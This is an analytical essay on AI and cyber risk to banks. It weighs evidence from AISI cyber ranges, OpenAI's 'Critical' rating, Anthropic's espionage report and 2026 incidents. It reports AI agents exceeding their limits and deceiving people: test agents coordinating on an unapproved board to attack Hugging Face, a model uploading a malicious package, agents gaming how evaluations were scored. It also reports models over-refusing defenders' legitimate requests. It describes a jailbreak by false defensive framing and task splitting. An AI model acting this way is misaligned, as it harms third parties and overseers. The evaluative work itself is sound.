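A supervisor doesn't always need to know how much AI adds to a risk. Suppose the failure of a payment system would cost the economy €100 billion, and a backup that costs €500 million a year would halve the chance of a failure. The backup is worth the money if the chance of failure without it is above 1% a year. If that chance is already 2% for reasons unrelated to AI, the authorities should buy the backup even if AI adds nothing. AI's contribution changes the decision only if the chance is below 1% without AI and above 1% with it.

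Waiting for a disaster would also be a poor way to find out, because a new backup takes years to build and a supervisor would learn very little from a quiet decade. If a crisis has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one.

Supervisors have another reason to step in, with or without AI. When a bank decides how much to spend on security, it counts its own potential losses but not those its failure would cause elsewhere, so it tends to spend too little for the financial system as a whole.

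*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of banks and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. The scores are more informative than the 92%, because a "deficiency" may be minor. They don't show that AI has made banks less secure, but banks with poor scores have good reason to improve anyway.

The ESRB has also worked on a way to decide when authorities should intervene, which Finadium's *ESRB proposes operational policy tools for pan-European cyber resilience* calls the "systemic impact tolerance objective". Authorities set a level of disruption beyond which they may have to act to prevent severe damage. They don't need to estimate what attackers can do. For example, they could decide that the economy can cope without a payment system for four hours but not for two days, and then check whether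 operators can restore it in time.

These arguments don't justify every precaution. In the payment example, if the chance of a failure were only 0.1% a year, the backup would cost ten times as much as it saved. A supervisor given a severe scenario without a likelihood can't judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. The ESRB could have given a rough probability range, as British intelligence analysts do.

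### What a false alarm would cost

The ESRB warns that repeated attacks could force banks to spend ever more on defence and divert resources from their main business. An exaggerated warning could have the same effect, and smaller banks would again find the extra spending hardest to afford.

Rushed patching could also cause the outages that supervisors want to prevent. If a bank installs 500 untested patches a year, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of bringing down an important service, the chance of at least one outage is about 39%. If testing reduces the risk of each patch to one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 5%. Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of major incidents at banks in the ECB's data, so a bank that rushed to stop attackers could easily cause more disruption than it prevented.

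If every bank bought the same AI security product, that would create a new shared weakness. The CrowdStrike outage did so much damage because many companies relied on one supplier's security software. The ESRB lists dependence on a few AI providers among its concerns, but its request for wider access to frontier models could increase that dependence.

A warning can also frighten customers, although this one is technical and gives them little reason to move their savings. It is more likely to damage the ESRB's credibility. If several years pass without a serious attack, banks may pay less attention the next time the ESRB calls a risk "severe".

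Supervisors have a strong case for inexpensive measures that also help against accidents, such as listing shared suppliers, testing backups and rehearsing how to restore payments. They need better evidence before they pressure banks to shorten testing on critical systems. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls in December for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers. Such answers may be adequate for temporarily blocking a vulnerable website, but they could be dangerous in a system that settles trades for hundreds of banks.

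The ESRB has promised to reassess the risk every quarter, which gives it a chance to correct a mistake. But it doesn't say in the warning what evidence would lead it to lower the rating.

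## How national agencies and AI companies answer the same questions

By December 2026, British government testers and the AI companies agreed that an AI model can take over a company network without human help, at least when nobody is defending it. They had far less evidence of how much real attackers gain from this. The NCSC said in two statements, made within six weeks of each other, that attackers benefit more for now and that defenders will benefit more in the long run if they act.

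The table compares the claims of national agencies and AI companies on three questions. The earliest claims come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

| Question | Source and date | Claim | Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI carry out an intrusion from start to finish? | NCSC, May 2025 | Attackers will develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | Classified intelligence, industry knowledge, open sources | "Unlikely" |
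| | Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude did 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign | The company's own logs | Stated as fact |
| | *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack | Published reports | Stated as fact |
| | AISI, April 2026 | Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself | 3 successes in 10 runs | "At least capable" |
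| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Its Astra model has reached the "Critical" level | Tests by OpenAI and an outside company | A category with published criteria |
| | AISI, December 2026 | Two models can break into a more secure network by themselves | 23 successes in 23 completed runs | "Could successfully compromise" |
| Do attackers gain in practice? | NCSC, May 2025 | AI will make attacks more frequent and intense | As above | "Almost certainly" |
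| | NCSC, quoted by Martin, November 2026 | AI-assisted attacks have risen since September | Reports from organisations under attack | "A marked rise", with no figure |
| Who benefits more? | Anthropic, April 2026 | Defenders, in the long run | The history of fuzzing | An expectation without a probability |
| | NCSC official, quoted by Martin, September 2026 | Attackers, for now | Reasoning | Defenders "simply cannot" use AI in the same way |
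| | NCSC, quoted by Martin, November 2026 | Defenders | Reasoning | Their advantage "will remain" but is "not a given" |

### AISI's test networks

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that it completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps overall, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, little better than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would probably have succeeded more often.

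Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so the failure revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself. A newer version of the model later finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to AISI. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones in three of ten, but with so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

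These networks were easy targets. They were small and had no security staff or defensive tools, the model started with a foothold, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore wrote in April that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI then built Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network has automated security controls and follows many standard defensive practices. The main difference from the earlier ranges is that AISI planted no way in. The purpose was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing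 of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Completed attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared this with the five months that people spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. AISI does not report how long human attackers take on Zero Energy.

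The model succeeded twelve times in a row, but it may still fail sometimes. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding all twelve times. Even 78% would be a very high rate against a network without a planted flaw.

AISI was most struck by how both Astra models got into the network. They treated it as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before, and in 2025 models lost track of what they had already tried.

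The test conditions limit what the score shows. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, so the result applies to someone who has bypassed them or has permission to use the model without them. No security team watched the network, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once detected. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

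AISI also misconfigured Zero Energy, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began with an attacker's foothold. The Last Ones gave models a foothold on purpose. So neither range tested the first stage of an intrusion, getting in from the internet, but AISI's results are strong evidence about all the later stages. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test starting with and without a foothold.

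AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' skill, since more time or better instructions could only have helped them, and AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with either. But the tests had no defenders, so the models might succeed less often in a real attack.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

"Critical" is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. One criterion is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. The rating covers what a model can do, but not how likely anyone is to use it for such an attack or how much damage would result.

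OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had reached this level and that it would delay the model's release. SecurityWeek describes the results behind the decision. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. In a separate test on recently disclosed flaws, it found two previously unknown flaws by itself. It also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it.

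Irregular, an outside company, got a less uniform result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, run with OpenAI, on 226 challenges built from real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model beat Zero Energy in every completed run, so a reader who knew only one of these results could badly overestimate or underestimate its ability.

AISI says its December results support the rating for both Astra models. They do, with the two reservations above: the models started from inside the network, and a network without defenders is only partly "hardened". The rating is also somewhat more credible because it led OpenAI to postpone selling the model.

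OpenAI can measure how well the safeguards work, which AISI's test left out. OpenAI reports that in its own test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tries eight times has about an even chance of getting through. In practice, OpenAI watches for people who keep trying and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

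### Anthropic's account of a spying campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, makes the best-known claim about AI in a real attack. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. The group directed Claude Code at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

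People chose the targets and built software that connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools. They told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from looking at a network to attacking it.

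Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It published no calculation, and the share depends heavily on what one counts. If Claude issued 10,000 commands and a person made six decisions, Claude did almost all the work by number of actions, but much less if one counts choosing the victim, building the software and deciding what to steal. An ordinary scanning program also performs nearly all the actions in a scan without running the operation. The number of human decisions is more useful because it shows what the attackers still had to supply.

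Claude also claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised Anthropic for naming no victims and publishing no indicators of compromise, the addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that other organisations could look for in their own records. Without these, outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account. An error in the announcement added to the doubts. It first described "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. The group mostly used common open-source tools, which leave few distinctive traces, and this partly excuses the lack of indicators. But Anthropic could still have published the addresses from which the group connected,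 or asked a victim or a government agency to confirm the account.

Other critics doubted that a model could do so much. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. This objection became much weaker five months later, when an ordinary coding agent completed RAND's simulated attacks from plain instructions. But the complaint about evidence remains valid, because a later model's test results can't confirm what happened to 30 organisations in 2025.

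### The break-ins of 2026

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The first such report came in July, when the attackers in a real-world incident turned out to be AI agents in a test.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing the individual steps, in a case the UN panel later described. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

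Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. Its models treated their surroundings as a simulation because testers had told them to expect one, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software collection. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Attackers had exploited a similar weakness in 2025 by telling Claude that its targets were clients.

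Martin says that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests, and that in most of the summer's cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026) reports that during an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions and tried to deceive real people. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but a model can cause trouble outside the laboratory without beating a hardened network, because many real organisations are easier to get into.

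These cases fill a gap in AISI's evidence. AISI's ranges started the models inside a network with no defenders on duty, whereas the agents began outside Hugging Face, a working company. The July case is also unusually well documented, because the company that owned the attacker's logs cooperated and METR could read what the agents wrote as they worked.

All these break-ins were accidents, however, and a count of "AI-driven attacks in 2026" should keep them separate from attacks by criminals or states. The developer supplied the model, the computing power and a task that called for hacking. A criminal would have to get a comparable model and find a way past its safeguards. Criminals also want something specific, such as a ransom or a certain company's designs, and have to avoid arrest. The agents broke into whichever systems were badly protected, which doesn't show that they could attack a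 chosen target without getting the criminal caught.

So the February statement is no longer true of AI in general, but it may still be true of deliberate attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* made it in a section on malicious use, where readers would take it to refer to criminals and states.

### What attackers do with it

The best recent evidence on real attackers comes from the NCSC, which said in November 2026 that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let AI agents operate hacking tools. Their makers designed them for red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack it and report the weaknesses. The most prominent is Artex. Martin writes that it was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned of its use by criminals and state-backed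 groups.

The NCSC says that, besides being fast and cheap, the frameworks search more thoroughly than people and learn from each failure. It calls this "an uplift in capability", although in the same post it says a typical attacker gains no new capability. Both can be true, because a person could have found the forgotten key to a server but might have given up first. The NCSC also says that none of the weaknesses involved was new, and that basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

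Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the agency's annual review, experts had still not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws that companies were fixing. This is consistent with the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, because attackers may have switched to the frameworks without attacking more often overall. The NCSC published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise is new activity. Martin's report also doesn't describe how far people steered the agents, so it is unclear whether any of these attacks was fully autonomous.

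The frameworks are "noisy", meaning that they set off many alarms, which makes the attacks easier to stop and to count. A recognisable tool is much better evidence that an attacker used AI than a well-written email is. But the NCSC is bound to have the most complete information about clumsy attackers, and it warns that future frameworks may be quieter.

AI companies often can't see this activity. The NCSC says the attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. A developer receives the requests sent through a reseller, but they come from the reseller's account. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail only because the group used Claude directly.

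AISI, by contrast, can test a model before release, with the safeguards off, and repeat the same attack a dozen times, which neither a victim nor an intelligence agency can do. That lets it measure how much better one model is than the last. But it doesn't observe real criminals in its cyber ranges, and it depends on developers to give it their models. So far no other company's model has a published result on Zero Energy, so OpenAI's lead there is due only to a lack of competitors.

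The NCSC is the only one of the three that can combine victims' reports with secret intelligence on who attacked them, but its assessments are also the hardest to check.

### Who benefits more

The NCSC's two answers to this question come from different people and cover different periods. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware reports back. Defenders lack such a signal, since a quiet week may mean that the new firewall rule worked or that nobody attacked.

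Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. Chismon wrote that some directors would see little difference between an attack that brings down their systems and a botched defence that does the same. So a person has to approve each risky defensive action, while the attacker's agents keep working.

This explains well why companies can't hand their networks over to AI, but it applies less to software developers. They can test a patch on a copy of the program and see whether the flaw is gone and the program still works, which gives them the kind of clear signal that Chismon says defence lacks. The systems in DARPA's contest did well at repair under those conditions. Chismon advises starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging other tasks partly by how easily someone could undo them.

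In its annual review in November, the NCSC argued that in the longer term the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. Martin also quotes the review's warning that this takes investment and discipline. The World Economic Forum had made much the same argument in May, but neither organisation has measured the advantage.

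The NCSC has a stake in this answer because two British projects make sense only if defenders can gain from AI. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of the NCSC's Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and the agency plans a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for flaws in important British systems. These projects could also produce the missing evidence, if the NCSC publishes how many attacks the agents stop and how often they break something.

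Anthropic's researchers had based a similar forecast in April on a comparison with fuzzing. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a fuzzer finds crashes that somebody then has to turn into an attack, while Mythos Preview also wrote the exploits.

Defenders' gains will also depend on whether they can use the models. Many found that frontier models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests. This gave them an advantage over criminals who have to get around the public version's refusals, but not over those who run open models.

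### Which claims have lasted

The NCSC made nearly the same claim twice in its May 2025 assessment, once with a probability and once without. It judged that attackers were "unlikely" (a chance of about 25% to 35%) to develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027, then wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". The first claim is consistent with the evidence so far, since no published case clearly shows an attacker doing this, and a single case wouldn't refute a forecast of about one in three. The second looks wrong after Zero Energy, where no human was in the loop in any of the 23 successful runs.

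Another unqualified statement in the same assessment has held up poorly. The NCSC wrote that in the near term only highly capable states, with the money, data and expertise, could use the full potential of AI in advanced operations. Eighteen months later, a model that OpenAI sells to the public could take over a hardened network for $168. The cost would hardly stop criminals from doing the same, and the main barrier is OpenAI's safeguards and vetting.

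Some of the NCSC's confident judgements have held up. It was "almost certain" that most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and the attackers behind the autumn's incidents did. It thought it "highly likely" that the most important development would be in finding and exploiting flaws, which fits the record number of patches in 2026. The agency also expected skilled attackers to use AI automation for both scale and evasion by 2027. That is half right so far, since the frameworks it has described offer plenty of scale but little evasion.

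Other confident forecasts are impossible for outsiders to check. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would "almost certainly" (with at least 95% certainty) increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. When the two years were up, Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

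Its forecasts for 2028 are easier to check because they name events, such as a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware. According to RUSI, large-scale exploitation of old technology is only "likely" by then. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to be using AI "routinely" in their operations, but this will be harder to confirm from public evidence.

AISI's cautious statements have held up better than its forecasts. In April it said it couldn't tell whether a model could attack a network with an alert security team, and it still can't. But it had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, and it says it has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. The NCSC responded to the result within hours. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling the test "a significant step up in cyber capability" and reports its advice to expose less to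 the internet and install patches within hours.

The claims about capability that proved wrong all underestimated AI. They were that AI could not attack autonomously, that skilled people would have to stay involved, and that a new test would remain challenging. But warnings about the number of attacks, including those from the head of the NCSC, have tended to go beyond what the evidence supports.
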